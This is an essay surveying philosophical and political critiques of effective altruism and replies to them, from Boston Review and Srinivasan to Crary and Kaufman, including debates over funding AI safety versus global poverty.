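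Acemoglu's last worry was about what people admire. He asked whether Bill Gates would have led a better life if regulators had let Microsoft build a stronger monopoly, and Gates had become twice as rich and given away twice as much. The editors of HistPhil wondered whether Wall Street would gradually change Wage's values. Singer had said that earning to give doesn't justify breaking the law. A jury later found Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, who had gone into finance in order to give, guilty of fraud. One case doesn't show that earning to give corrupts people, but Acemoglu was right to take the possibility seriously.

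### Who gets a say?

Rubenstein, a political theorist, accepted that some donations do vastly more good than others and that donors should prefer those, but she objected to the movement around this idea. She argued that if an altruist is someone who helps strangers, a poor woman who spends all her time lifting her own village out of poverty doesn't count as one, so a movement of altruists against poverty leaves out the poor. She thought Wage's burning building analogy made this worse by inviting donors to see themselves as heroes and ignoring what rich countries did to cause poverty. She also noted that groups such as Giving What We Can encourage members to make commitments to one another and not to poor people. Matthews made a similar complaint about self-congratulation, but about a different cause.

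She also argued on practical grounds that once donors have paid for the cheap health programmes, further progress will require political reform, which outsiders can achieve only by working with activists in poor countries and often following their lead. A movement that has spent years admiring its donors, she thought, will not have learned to do that. She suggested a database of effective social movements, especially in poor countries, that want outside support.

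Deaton likewise asked why nobody had consulted the poor, and cited polls in which Africans' priorities differed from the donors'. This puzzled Singer, because GiveDirectly gives people cash that they can refuse or spend as they choose. That is a good reply about an individual household's choices, but cash transfers don't give the poor any say in which charities GiveWell recommends or in what rich countries do to them.

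Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who sat on GiveWell's board, called effective altruists "unabashed technocrats". He suspected that they would choose rule by experts over democracy if they could design a society from scratch. Singer answered that Bentham and his utilitarian followers had led the movement for democratic reform in Britain, because democracy gives rulers a reason to serve the people they rule. He didn't know how many effective altruists also valued democracy for its own sake. Here he partly conceded Reich's point, since someone who values democracy only for its results could give it up if experts promised better ones.

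The remaining respondents raised narrower questions:

- Larissa MacFarquhar, a writer for the New Yorker, called effective altruism "the drone program of altruism", and feared that giving at such a distance would weaken the feelings that make people generous.
- Paul Brest, a former foundation president, asked whether effective altruists were relying on other donors to pay for the arts that they too enjoyed.
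- Emma Saunders-Hastings discussed what to do when respecting people's choices conflicts with improving their welfare.
- András Miklós asked why the movement addressed individuals and had so little to say about companies.
- Leila Janah, a social entrepreneur, praised GiveWell's measurements, according to a blogger's notes on Janah's forum response (2021), but worried about donors who work for firms that undermine the rights of the poor.
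- Catherine Tumber compared donors like Wage to Andrew Carnegie, who gave away a fortune that he had made by exploiting his workers, as the same blogger's notes on Tumber's forum response (2021) record. Singer told her to produce evidence that Wage's trading harmed anyone.

### Gabriel on the worst off

The philosopher Iason Gabriel objected to the goal of maximizing total welfare itself. He argued that donors who seek only the largest total gain will often pass over the people in greatest need, who often live in remote places, can't read, or have disabilities that make them expensive to help.

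Gabriel's longer paper on the same themes, *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, compares two programmes. One lifts literate men in cities out of poverty, with considerable success. The other works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside and achieves less in total. The kind of effective altruist he describes would fund the first, and if every donor reasoned this way, nobody would reach the widows. In another example, campaigners ask for money to win safety laws for dangerous factories, but the laws would also reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel expects most effective altruists to refuse, because the factories make people better off overall. A person who believes in rights may reply that it is wrong to let a few workers die so that many can prosper.

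The first problem is easier to fix than the second. Gabriel suggests giving extra weight to benefits for the worst off. If the men gain 100 units of welfare and the widows 60, the men's programme scores higher, but if the widows' units count double, the widows' programme scores higher, by 120 to 100. Donors can do this with their existing methods and only have to argue about the weight. Rights are different because they are supposed to forbid certain trades whatever the totals. Gabriel proposes checking every recommended programme for serious harms to individuals. He concludes that the movement as a whole deserves support.

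Singer replied in the forum that effective altruists have no party line on justice. In the book he also warns against reasoning that would lead to violating people's rights today "for the sake of some distant future good", and he mentions Stalin and Mao.

### Singer's reply, and why Kuhn found it slippery

Several respondents had broadly objected that effective altruists treat the symptoms of poverty and neglect its political causes. Clough (2015) discussed this objection in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, published in *Boston Review* on 14 July, and Srinivasan returned to it in September.

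Singer replied that effective altruists would estimate a reform's chance of success and how much good it would do, then work for it if its expected value was higher than that of bed nets. Evidence that another strategy works better could never refute effective altruism, he argued, "because effective altruists will then adopt that strategy". He added that we often don't know the root causes of poverty, or can't change them when we do, and that treating symptoms still saves lives and preserves people's sight.

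Ben Kuhn, an effective altruist himself, thought the forum was perhaps the most solid set of criticisms the movement had received, but in *The Slippery Utilitarian* he accused Singer of dodging them. The principle that people should improve the world as effectively as possible is nearly impossible to refute. But effective altruism is also a group of people who have reached particular conclusions about how to do that, and they can be wrong. The critics said the group had overlooked good political strategies. Replying that effective altruists would adopt any good strategy is like answering complaints about a fund's portfolio by promising to buy whatever shares are best. Kuhn wanted Singer either to show that the critics' strategies were worse or to admit that the movement had made a mistake.

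Kuhn was right about this part of Singer's reply, which ran together two things that Gabriel's paper distinguishes. "Thin" effective altruism holds only that we should do the most good we can, while the "thick" version adds a focus on welfare and a preference for methods such as randomised trials. Singer defended the thin version when the respondents had attacked the thick one. However, his point about root causes did answer them, because it gave a reason to expect political work to fail.

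Luke Muehlhauser, who had just left the top job at MIRI to work at GiveWell, gave a more concrete defence in a comment on Kuhn's post. He wrote that Open Philanthropy already had new programmes on criminal justice, immigration and macroeconomic policy. It also wanted to look into structural reforms that would reduce global poverty, but had decided it didn't yet have the staff. This makes it hard to say that effective altruists were blind to politics, but it also confirms that in 2015 the largest funder was leaving out the kind of politics that Deaton and Acemoglu cared about most.

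### Too cautious about poverty, too reckless about AI?

Some of the forum's objections apply better to AI safety than to bed nets. Reich's question about who decides is more pressing for AI because nobody could opt out of a superintelligence, whereas a family can refuse a net. That question is mainly for the people building such a system, and less for those trying to make it safe. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as Gabriel does, would usually favour malaria victims, who are among the poorest people alive, over future generations, who may well be richer than we are.

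Gabriel and Acemoglu both went on to work on AI. Gabriel joined Google DeepMind, where he has written about which values an AI system should follow when people disagree about morality. This is a more developed version of the question about "friendly" AI that Carey could not answer. Acemoglu opened a later Boston Review forum, *Redesigning AI*, and Reich was one of the respondents. In a Prospect article quoted by MIT, Acemoglu argues that AI's effects on jobs and democracy depend on choices about how to develop it. He is still asking how a powerful technology affects institutions, which is a different worry from Bostrom's.

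The complaint about measurement seems to contradict the one in Vox. In July, Boston Review (2015) introduced effective altruism as giving guided by "measurable results", but in August Matthews described people who relied on made-up probabilities.

Both descriptions could be accurate because they were mostly about different people. GiveWell asked for strong evidence and recommended charities for the global poor, while MIRI's donors supported research that no trial could test. In the 2014 survey, nearly three times as many people had given to the Against Malaria Foundation as to MIRI.

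But some individuals and organisations supported both poverty programmes and work on extinction, and they faced a different criticism. In *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, Gabriel and McElwee (2019) describe the movement's favoured poverty programmes as "low-value/high-confidence" and its work on extinction as "high-value/low-confidence". They think it quite likely that political reforms with medium value and medium confidence would be a better bet against poverty than those programmes.

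Suppose a donor has $1 million. By MacAskill's estimate of the cost of saving a life, bed nets would save about 290 lives. A campaign against harmful trade rules might have one chance in ten of saving 10,000 people, which is 1,000 expected lives. AI research might have one chance in a million of saving all 7 billion people then alive, which is 7,000 expected lives. Only the first estimate comes from research. A donor can insist on good evidence and choose the nets, or follow expected value and choose AI research, and be consistent either way. But a donor who funds both and rejects the campaign because its results are too uncertain is holding politics to a stricter standard than AI.

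A donor can have good reasons to skip the campaign. Powerful people may spend money to defeat it, whereas AI safety in 2015 had few organised opponents. The donor may also know too little about trade policy to tell a good campaign from a bad one, though most donors knew even less about superintelligence. Both reasons need evidence, and Singer didn't offer any in his reply.

Singer's reply to the forum also made the movement more vulnerable to Matthews's criticism. He admitted that nobody can test large reforms in randomised trials, and said effective altruists would estimate their expected value anyway. Those estimates would depend on someone's judgment about an event that has never happened, which is what Matthews disliked about the case for AI safety. Anyone who accepts such estimates for trade reform can't dismiss them for AI just because they are guesses, and would have to show that the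 guesses about AI are worse. They probably were worse in 2015, because historians can study hundreds of political campaigns, including many that failed, and MIRI had no such record.

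## What did Amia Srinivasan argue in the London Review of Books?

Srinivasan's review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* is called *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, but only two of its roughly twenty paragraphs concern AI. She was mainly interested in what happens when people try to settle moral and political questions by calculation, and she used AI as an example of the calculation going wrong. She talked to MacAskill at length before publishing, and she didn't reject everything he recommends. Halfway through reading the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly.

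### Where calculation helps least

She begins with cases that suit MacAskill's method. He compares health benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. On this scale, a year with AIDS is worth 0.5 without antiretroviral drugs and 0.9 with them, and a year of blindness is worth 0.4. If the drugs improve a 40-year-old's next five years and then add five more, they provide (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who lives to 70 provides 0.6 × 50 = 30, so a donor who can afford only one treatment should cure the blindness.

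Srinivasan had doubts even here, because people on dialysis rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need it guess 0.39. The patients may have a better idea of what life on dialysis is like, or they may have forgotten what it is like to be healthy.

Srinivasan's main objection is to using the same method in politics. MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to run for Parliament. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs, and he combined those odds with an estimate of the resources an MP controls. He valued her attempt at £8 million, enough to recommend it. Srinivasan asks how the method would apply to someone who wanted to be an anti-capitalist revolutionary. That person would have to put a value and a probability on a society nobody has ever seen. She argues that the shakier the figures are, the more people fall back on common sense,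 and that they already know from common sense that American prisons need fixing.

Srinivasan is right that a calculation based on guesses adds little authority to a conclusion. But while common sense is enough for a funder to see that prisons and factory farms are bad, it is much less help in deciding which problem should get the next million dollars. Even a rough estimate may show that funding work on one would do a hundred times as much good as funding work on the other.

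She also concedes that the theory doesn't rule out revolution. If overthrowing capitalism would do the most good, effective altruists should support it, and they could earn to give for the cause, as Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx. They could also count justice or dignity as goods alongside health. Simpson (2016), in *Moral Renegades*, another review of MacAskill's book, agrees that MacAskill's principles wouldn't rule out a revolution just because its chance of success was tiny. Srinivasan's complaint is therefore mainly about what effective altruists end up choosing, rather than what the theory permits.

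### The two paragraphs about AI

Srinivasan argues that a calculation people can adjust to get the answer they want is worse than a useless one. Her example is effective altruism's turn to AI, for which she relies on Matthews's report from EA Global at Google and Bostrom's calculation about 10^52 future lives.

That sum is an odd example, because its answer hardly depends on the probabilities and nobody needs to bend them. Her charge fits the more modest estimates better. Wiblin's range for a career spent on preventing a catastrophe is seven to 7,000 expected lives. MacAskill's figure for the financier, 580, falls within that range, so anyone who already prefers one of these careers can justify it by choosing a high or low estimate.

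Srinivasan also misdescribes what effective altruists wanted. She writes that their "favoured solution is to invest more money in AI research", which doesn't distinguish research on making AI safe from research on making it more capable. One commenter on the movement's forum pointed out that people worried about extinction were, if anything, reluctant to fund AI research in general.

The mistake makes her case look stronger than it is. A technology investor has an obvious reason to welcome the claim that charity should pay for AI research, but less reason to welcome a warning that computers may kill everyone. She left out one of Matthews's better points, that safety research might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

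She then moves from AI to power. She says MacAskill's book hardly mentions the causes of global misery, among them debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour, and uses the word "oppression" only once. It describes giving as a bargain, like a "99 per cent off sale". In her view, the movement doesn't try to understand how power works "except to better align itself with it". When she took the careers quiz on the 80,000 Hours website, the recommended career was management consultant. When she changed her answers to say that she was bad at maths, the recommendation was politics.

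This is good evidence about the book and the quiz, but it goes too far as a description of the whole movement. Srinivasan herself mentions that some effective altruists were taking up immigration reform and factory farming. However, she found no theory of why some countries stay poor, and a campaign to change one policy doesn't require one.

### The friend and the hospital

The last argument in the essay would apply even if every number were accurate. If you could spend a few hours either with a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity, a strict utilitarian, who thinks only total welfare matters, would tell you to earn the money. A more relaxed effective altruist would let you stay with your friend, provided you do enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks both misunderstand the situation, because the reason to stay is that your friend is in distress, regardless of how much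 you have donated.

Her other example comes from MacAskill, who had visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with fistula, an injury from childbirth, and had hugged some of the patients. He later decided against giving to the Fistula Foundation, which supports the hospital, because he could help more people elsewhere. He wrote that it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem up close and not another. Srinivasan answers that it is equally arbitrary which friends and family we have, but that an accident can come to matter morally once it is part of somebody's life. She suggests that even a brief hug or word of thanks might be enough. She also asks whether it is fair to the women that their condition costs too much to be worth treating.

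The friend is the more convincing example. Friends have shared years of their lives and rely on each other, unlike a patient and a visitor who hugs them. If brief meetings gave people a strong claim on a donor's money, that claim would go to people who live where donors travel. Gabriel's illiterate widows in remote villages would do even worse under that rule than under MacAskill's.

The hospital example is also hard to reconcile with her earlier charge. MacAskill had an emotional reason to give there, but his method led him to a conclusion he presumably did not want. She could reply that the figures for fistula and malaria are fairly good, and that the temptation arises where figures are poor.

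She also objects that effective altruists either demand the most good possible, which almost nobody could live by, or ask only that people make things better, which every decent person already agrees with. The effective altruist who answered the essay on the movement's forum proposed a third option, which is to do the most good you can with a significant share of your resources, at least a tenth. That answers the dilemma and leaves plenty of time for the friend, but it doesn't address her point about why you should stay with the friend.

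### What is a revolution worth?

The same forum writer, who thought the essay was among the most thoughtful outside criticism for some time, tried to put her complaint about politics into symbols. Suppose a reformed system would be worth V, and your efforts have a probability P of bringing it about. Working for it is then worth V × P, and you should do it if that beats the next best thing you could do. This is much the same answer that Singer had given his critics in Boston Review, but the forum writer went on to ask where effective altruists might be going wrong, and offered four readings of Srinivasan:

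- They think only about what individuals can do, so they never notice how large V is.
- V × P is hard to estimate, so they retreat to comfortable projects that leave the political system alone, although changing it would do more good.
- V × P is low, but people should work for change anyway, for reasons other than its consequences.
- V × P is low for each person acting alone, but many people could achieve a great deal if they found a way to coordinate.

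The writer thought that most effective altruists had thought of systemic change but doubted that its value was large. Past attempts to design new societies had gone badly, and one commenter added that anti-capitalist revolutions had caused tens of millions of deaths. That is a serious objection to revolution, but a much weaker one to reforming debt or trade, which Srinivasan also lists.

The writer disputed the idea that difficult calculations deter effective altruists, pointing out that they back long shots more readily than most people, as their work on existential risk shows. But this again raises the problem that they hold AI and politics to different standards, which the writer admitted might be partly due to bias.

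Srinivasan appeals to reasons other than consequences when she writes about the friend, and about refusing to sell subprime mortgages even when the profits would do more good than harm. But she doesn't use this appeal to argue for political reform.

Coordination is the only reading that holds up, and the writer called it the most worrying for the movement if true. For example, if a thousand donors with $1,000 each all buy bed nets, they save about 290 people by MacAskill's estimate. A campaign for fairer trade rules would save 1,000 people, but it achieves nothing with less than the full $1 million. A donor who expects the other 999 to buy nets correctly concludes that P is zero, and buys nets too. If every donor reasons this way, the group saves about 700 fewer people than it could have.

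The writer compared this kind of problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by letting the others down. The donors are in a better position than the prisoners, because they all want the same result and would happily join the campaign if they trusted the others to. A single rich funder could also pay the whole million. Money helps less when a campaign needs many people, such as strikers, to commit before they know whether enough others will. The writer had at first struggled to name anything effective altruists should do differently because of the essay, but later said that this point needed more thought.

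A later commenter believed that the exercise had missed Srinivasan's point. On this reading, she wanted effective altruists first to learn how power works from socialist, feminist and anti-racist scholars who trace many of the world's worst problems to capitalist institutions. She wasn't asking them to spend more on systemic change. Without that understanding of power, the commenter thought, people would put the wrong values into V × P.

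This fits the essay, especially its remark about power, better than any of the four readings. It also shows where the essay is least developed, because Srinivasan lists the causes of misery without arguing for how much each contributes or what anyone should do about it. Another commenter thought it hopeless to debate someone who objects to your entire worldview, but that seems too pessimistic. Whether debt or trade rules keep a particular country poor is partly a question of fact, and effective altruists could investigate it without first becoming socialists.

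### McMahan's defence

McMahan (2016), a professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, was much less patient with Srinivasan. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, he accuses her and several other philosophers of mocking people who are trying to prevent suffering, and of recycling an objection by Bernard Williams. Williams argued in the 1970s that utilitarianism alienates people from the projects and relationships that make their lives worth living.

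McMahan first replies that effective altruists needn't be utilitarians. Singer's drowning child argument, for example, depends only on an intuition that almost everybody shares. McMahan then argues that an appeal to one's own life would justify too much. If having my own projects excuses me from saving a stranger, it should also excuse me from the duty not to kill one, whenever killing matters as much to my projects.

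McMahan's challenge is reasonable against anyone who uses the personal point of view as an excuse, but Srinivasan mostly uses it differently. She says that because it is your life, you shouldn't make money by exploiting people, even to fund good works. Her view adds a restriction on what you may do, rather than the permission McMahan worries about. His argument also doesn't apply to her example of the bereaved friend, because Srinivasan was explaining why you should stay and never claimed that friendship excuses you from helping strangers.

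He does better on her complaint that effective altruists think only about individuals. "I am neither a community nor a state", he writes, and a person can decide only their own actions. He argues that some people should work on institutions while others help the poor directly, just as a doctor who treats the wounded has no duty to end the war instead. He also warns that people who hear that poverty is a job for states and classes may happily leave it to them.

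Simpson wasn't satisfied with this. In revolutions, the early labour movement and the struggle for civil rights, people asked one another to stop thinking about their own contribution and share the fate of the group. A good soldier wants to win the war and doesn't mind who gets the credit. Simpson granted that the difference matters only if the fight against poverty needs such solidarity and if trying to maximise one's own impact would damage it. He was unsure about both, and thought effective altruists might make good allies in that fight. His doubt is close to the forum writer's worry about coordination, which McMahan's doctor doesn't resolve, because a doctor can treat patients without knowing what anybody else will do, whereas a striker needs others to strike too.

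McMahan also accuses critics of "moral exhibitionism" when they reveal in parentheses how much they have given to charity. He doesn't name anyone, but Srinivasan's remark about GiveDirectly is in parentheses. She didn't say how much she gave.

McMahan leaves large parts of her essay unanswered. He never mentions AI, and he describes the movement's main goal as relieving poverty and disease, so he doesn't discuss whether people can bend uncertain estimates to suit themselves. On politics he concedes more than his tone suggests. He finds Deaton and Clough "quite forceful" on the harm that aid can do, for instance when it keeps people just content enough not to rebel, or frees a dictator's own money for weapons. In these cases donors do harm because they haven't understood how power works, as Srinivasan had warned.

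### Rubenstein's hidden curriculum

Jennifer Rubenstein, who had contributed to the Boston Review forum, reviewed MacAskill's and Singer's books together in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (2016). She borrows the phrase "robot apocalypse" from Srinivasan for a list of "exotic causes" that also includes slowing ageing and blowing up asteroids, but says little else about AI. She counts the forum discussion of Srinivasan's essay among the best critical writing on the movement.

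Rubenstein improves on the political objection by separating two versions of it. She thinks effective altruists can easily answer critics who say that political reform would do more good than bed nets, by accepting less certainty in return for larger benefits. Her own concern is that effective altruists see the world in terms of people's needs and rarely in terms of injustice or domination, and adding a few campaign groups to a list of recommended charities wouldn't change that.

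She also warns that political work can do harm. An American law that made companies trace "conflict minerals" from the Democratic Republic of the Congo did little to stop the fighting, according to activists in both countries, and made life much worse for miners and their families.

Rubenstein worries most about effective altruism's "hidden curriculum", the lessons it teaches without intending to. These include the heroic self-image and the exclusion of the poor that she had criticised in the forum, but she thinks effective altruists also learn to treat doing good as an individual project and to regard anger as out of place. When she submitted a post to Giving What We Can's blog, she read in the instructions that the blog used photographs of "smiley, happy people". She thinks this cheerfulness hides injustice. For example, a child's malaria looks like bad luck until you learn that corrupt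 officials have drained the health budget, which makes it an injustice and anger a fitting response.

Rubenstein admits she can't show how far members absorb these lessons. A survey could test this by asking new and long-standing members why they think poor countries are poor and comparing their answers.

### Crary, from animals to AI

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, has taken the criticism furthest. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), she cites Srinivasan's essay several times and thanks her for discussions over several years. But Srinivasan was one influence among several, and Crary says that a meeting of animal advocates in Miami in February 2020 prompted the article. Many of them described losing money and reputation after effective altruists judged their work ineffective.

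Crary connects the political objection to the philosophical one. Crary argues that people can see what matters morally only with a sensitivity they develop by engaging with the world, so there is no neutral standpoint from which one action does the "most good". On this view, the critics who draw on Williams were saying that someone who looks at life from nowhere in particular can't tell what is right, and McMahan misread them as asking to protect themselves at other people's expense. If so, V × P would be the wrong thing to calculate, whatever the numbers. Effective altruists couldn't make up for neglecting politics by adding social movements to their calculations, because such calculations can't measure the injustices those movements fight.

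Crary's main evidence comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities on effective altruist principles. Of the nine groups it rated most highly in 2019, at least eight dealt with farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. This shows a preference for modest reform, but it doesn't show that the preference is bad for animals. Crary accepts that better conditions could hasten the end of factory farms. Donors also still have to choose between options such as an animal sanctuary and a campaign against new farms. Crary would have them rely on judgment informed by history and politics, which is sensible, but well-informed people can disagree, and she doesn't explain how to settle such disagreements.

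In 2023 Crary and two colleagues published a collection of critical essays with a foreword by Srinivasan. In the foreword, she finds it striking that effective altruists have seen so little of value in long-standing movements for the rights of workers, women and people of colour. Oxford Public Philosophy's *The Poverty of Effective Altruism* calls the foreword incisive.

AI became central to Crary's work the same year. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) attacks the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should be a moral priority. Ord had ranked climate change below AI as a threat to human survival, partly because climate change was more likely to cause extinction indirectly, by making societies unstable. Crary doesn't see why this makes climate change less urgent, and suspects that longtermists prefer to focus on AI because they think they can deal with it using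 the tools they already have. This is a more precise version of Srinivasan's charge that people hear what they want to hear. Another, less suspicious explanation is that far more people were already working on climate change.

By 2026 Crary had turned to criticising the AI companies. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a lecture in Delft, argues that longtermism lets these companies present the race to build human-level AI as philanthropy. If trillions of future lives depend on the technology, then biased algorithms, exploited workers and data centres' energy use all look minor.

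The argument works reasonably well against people who warn about AI while building it, but badly against people who want to stop it. Crary counts Yudkowsky among the longtermists' allies, yet reports that he wants to halt AI research and would bomb rogue data centres, a position no company could want as cover. A month earlier, in a speech at the Oxford Union, *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, Crary (2026) had complained that technology companies were abandoning their safety work, and called this worse than using philanthropy to polish their image. Srinivasan, by contrast, had treated such work as a distraction from fighting malaria.

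Unlike Srinivasan, Crary also gives a reason to doubt that today's AI will become dangerously powerful. Crary argues that systems could improve themselves explosively only if they were agents, and that an agent must be able to step back from its impulses and ask whether to act on them. Crary sees no reason to expect this of language models. But by the spring of 2026 programmers were already giving these models long tasks to carry out on their own, so the doubt applies only to agency in this demanding sense. A system that can find and exploit weaknesses in other computers could do a great deal of harm without questioning its impulses.

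## Why did effective altruists who doubted AI risk defend its place in the movement?

Jeff Kaufman went to EA Global at Google to argue that effective altruists should put global poverty first. He told his audience that people working on AI risk had no good way to tell whether they were making progress. Two weeks later he defended their place in the movement, though he still thought they were wrong. Scott Alexander and two staff members at the Centre for Effective Altruism offered similar defences, which would hold even if AI safety were not the best use of a donation.

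### Kaufman's case for poverty

Kaufman had expected to sit on a panel but learned about two hours beforehand that he was supposed to give a talk. *Why Global Poverty?*, the published version of the talk, compares what charities and rich governments pay to keep people alive. Britain's National Health Service would fund a new treatment if a year of healthy life cost less than about $50,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency would make companies spend up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. GiveWell's very rough estimates in 2015 were $2,300 to save a life with bed nets and $75 for a healthy year through deworming.

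The agency's limit is nearly 4,000 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets, and the health service's is about 670 times the cost of a healthy year through deworming. GiveWell's figures were uncertain. MacAskill's estimate of the cost of saving a life was about 50% higher, and Deaton doubted that deworming worked equally well everywhere. But even if the true costs were ten times GiveWell's figures, the limits would still be nearly 400 times and about 67 times as high.

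That makes bed nets a bargain compared with what rich governments buy, but Kaufman also had to show that there was no better bargain. He objected that AI safety lacked feedback. People who buy something bad for themselves can complain or go to another shop, but when a charity buys something bad for a stranger, the stranger may not even know that it was supposed to arrive. Charities can reduce this problem by asking people what they need, giving them cash or running experiments. A mathematician couldn't use any of these methods to find out whether a theorem about AI will ever matter.

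Kaufman placed the threats to humanity along a spectrum. He put asteroids at one end, because astronomers understand them fairly well and governments already pay to track them, so another donation adds little. He put AI at the other end, because few people worked on it and a donor might make a large difference but couldn't find out whether they had. He wondered whether there was a "sweet spot" in between, but said he knew of no good candidate. Pandemics seem like a good candidate. Outbreaks are common enough for health officials to learn from them, and Open Philanthropy already ranked biosecurity above AI.

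A lack of feedback is a good reason to expect less from a donation, but it doesn't show that the donation is worthless. Somebody has to work on a problem before anyone knows how to measure progress on it. Kaufman himself said the choice between causes wasn't settled.

### Why keep people who are probably wrong?

Kaufman published *Dismissing Causes* on 12 August 2015, two days after the Vox article. He asked readers to imagine a donor who pays for wells and hears that bed nets do more good. The donor should listen, even though nets are a different cause. People who accept this spend a lot of time comparing causes and soon reach questions that have no consensus answer, such as how much animals matter or whether anyone can make progress without feedback.

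Kaufman thought disagreements about which cause to support were useful because they help people find mistakes in their own reasoning. In his view, a good conversation is one in which a person says they would have expected the other to support a different cause, given the other's values, and asks what they themselves are missing, rather than asking why the other is wasting their time. He urged people whose causes had been dismissed in that way not to give up on effective altruism, which "is and must be a broad tent" because its knowledge was "still early and incomplete".

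This is a good reason for someone who doubts AI risk to want supporters of AI safety research in the movement, but Kaufman's own objection weakens it. A trial can settle a disagreement about bed nets. But if nobody can tell whether AI safety research is working, its supporters have no results to show the doubters, and the two groups could stay in the same movement for decades without learning much from each other.

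In *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?*, the philosopher Amy Berg (2018) argues against members who want to include anyone who promotes their own values effectively, even when another choice would do more good overall. She thinks this is inconsistent with what the movement is. Kaufman had made a similar distinction in a footnote. He wrote that someone may have a valid reason to help people who have suffered as they have, while knowing that there are much worse problems, but he did not count this as trying to do the most good. Supporters of AI safety met this standard because they claimed that their cause did more good than the others. The standard is harder to apply when the disagreement is about values, such as whether it matters morally that more people come into existence.

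### Would the money have gone to bed nets?

On 16 August, in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism*, Kaufman addressed an outsider who thinks AI safety is a waste of money and therefore warns people away from the whole movement. He thought most donors to AI safety would have spent the money on themselves if they had never heard of effective altruism. A few people had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but far more had joined the movement and greatly increased their giving to poverty charities and other "clearly good things". On this view, the poor are better off because of the movement even if the AI safety donations achieve nothing.

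That is a strong reply to the outsider, but it doesn't answer Matthews. Suppose a student hears about malaria at university and gives $3,000 a year to buy bed nets. Three years later, a friend in the movement persuades the student to give the money to MIRI instead. Without effective altruism, the student would have given nothing, so the donation to MIRI is new money. But if the movement had existed and ignored AI, the student would still be buying bed nets and saving about one life a year. Matthews was worried about what the movement was turning into, so he could accept everything Kaufman said about the outsider and still object to the friend persuading the student to switch.

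Kaufman gave no figures, but Sebastian Farquhar, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, later listed some for 2015 in comments on the movement's forum. He wrote that GiveWell moved more than $20 million to charities, not counting Good Ventures, and Giving What We Can moved more than $3 million. The Future of Life Institute committed about $7 million in grants, and the Leverhulme foundation, which funds academic research in Britain, gave $15 million for work on existential risk.

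Hardly any of that $22 million for existential risk would otherwise have bought bed nets. Most of the institute's grants came from Musk's gift, and Leverhulme would presumably have funded other research instead. Only Open Philanthropy's contribution of about $1.2 million clearly came from a funder that was also paying for work on poverty. So Kaufman was probably right that the money was mostly new, but it came mainly from one billionaire and one foundation, whereas he had been writing about ordinary people who start to give.

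The evidence about ordinary donors is weaker. Farquhar reported that Giving What We Can raised roughly $100 for every dollar it spent, after adjusting for what members would have given anyway. The figure would be $5 if members gave nothing more. The difference is donations that members had pledged but not yet made, and neither figure separates donors to AI from the rest. Farquhar also admitted that "we don't have good access to the counterfactuals" about how much of the Centre's income came from outside the movement.

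Researchers could test Kaufman's claim by asking MIRI's donors for records of what they gave, and to whom, before they came across effective altruism. Matthews's worry would be harder to test. University groups could run the same introductory course with and without a session on AI, randomly assign students to one version, and compare their gifts to poverty charities five years later. If the students who had heard about AI gave just as much, that would suggest Matthews's worry doesn't apply to them.

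Nobody seems to have run that experiment. The closest evidence is the 2019 survey, in which nearly a quarter of respondents had once put poverty first and no longer did. Some of them probably moved their donations too, which supports Matthews's argument. But the survey doesn't measure how many people joined because of AI and then also gave to malaria charities.

Kaufman's argument also doesn't apply to Good Ventures. The foundation would have given its money away whatever its founders thought about AI, so its AI safety grants didn't increase the total given to charity.

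### The Centre's reply

Farquhar posted *Effective altruism is a big tent* on 24 August. Michelle Hutchinson, Owen and Becky Cotton-Barratt, Bernadette Young, Nick Beckstead and others contributed, but according to a footnote, the text represents only Hutchinson's and Farquhar's views because the others had not seen the final draft. It was therefore not quite an official position. Still, Beckstead, who wrote his thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future, helped with a reply that refused to call global poverty a "rounding error".

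Hutchinson and Farquhar admitted that there was some truth in the charge of self-congratulation, but they also made a modest case for AI safety. They called the concern speculative, but argued that governments and laws change more slowly than technology, so it made sense for some people to think about the risk before it became urgent. They wrote that not everyone should do this, but that some effective altruists thought the right number was "quite a bit above zero". They also named four organisations that focused on poor countries: Giving What We Can, GiveWell, The Life You Can Save and Charity Science.

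In the comments, a reader said that a stronger word than "some" would have been safe. The reader pointed out that plenty of people who wouldn't give their own next donation to an AI charity would still want AI safety to get something if they were dividing up all the money in the world. These views are compatible. A donor might think AI safety should get $20 million a year, expect Musk and others to provide it, and so buy bed nets. The reader thought effective altruists hid this by habitually talking about the single best cause.

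The distinction explains how someone could doubt AI safety as a donor and defend it as a member. But the claim that the right number of researchers is "above zero" is weak, because someone can accept it and still think there are too many. Hutchinson and Farquhar's point that people focused on AI were in the minority also adds little to the defense, because a minority can grow.

### Alexander's chickens

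*Stop Adding Zeroes* is mostly about probabilities, but Alexander ended it with a defence of odd causes. He thought effective altruists had founded their movement on a willingness to take calculations seriously even when the answers looked strange. For example, someone who wants to reduce suffering might find that they should think mainly about chickens. He would welcome anyone who made a good-faith effort to follow such reasoning even a little.

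Matthews cared a great deal about farm animals, and Alexander warned that critics could use the same arguments against him. They could ask how anyone can worry about chickens while millions of families live on the minimum wage, or who besides white men would join a movement that worried about chickens. Alexander borrowed a parable from the writer Malcolm Muggeridge, in which everyone in the world is on one train and each passenger wants a different station. When the train speeds through one passenger's stop, the others cheer because they expect to reach their own sooner, but the train speeds through their stops too.

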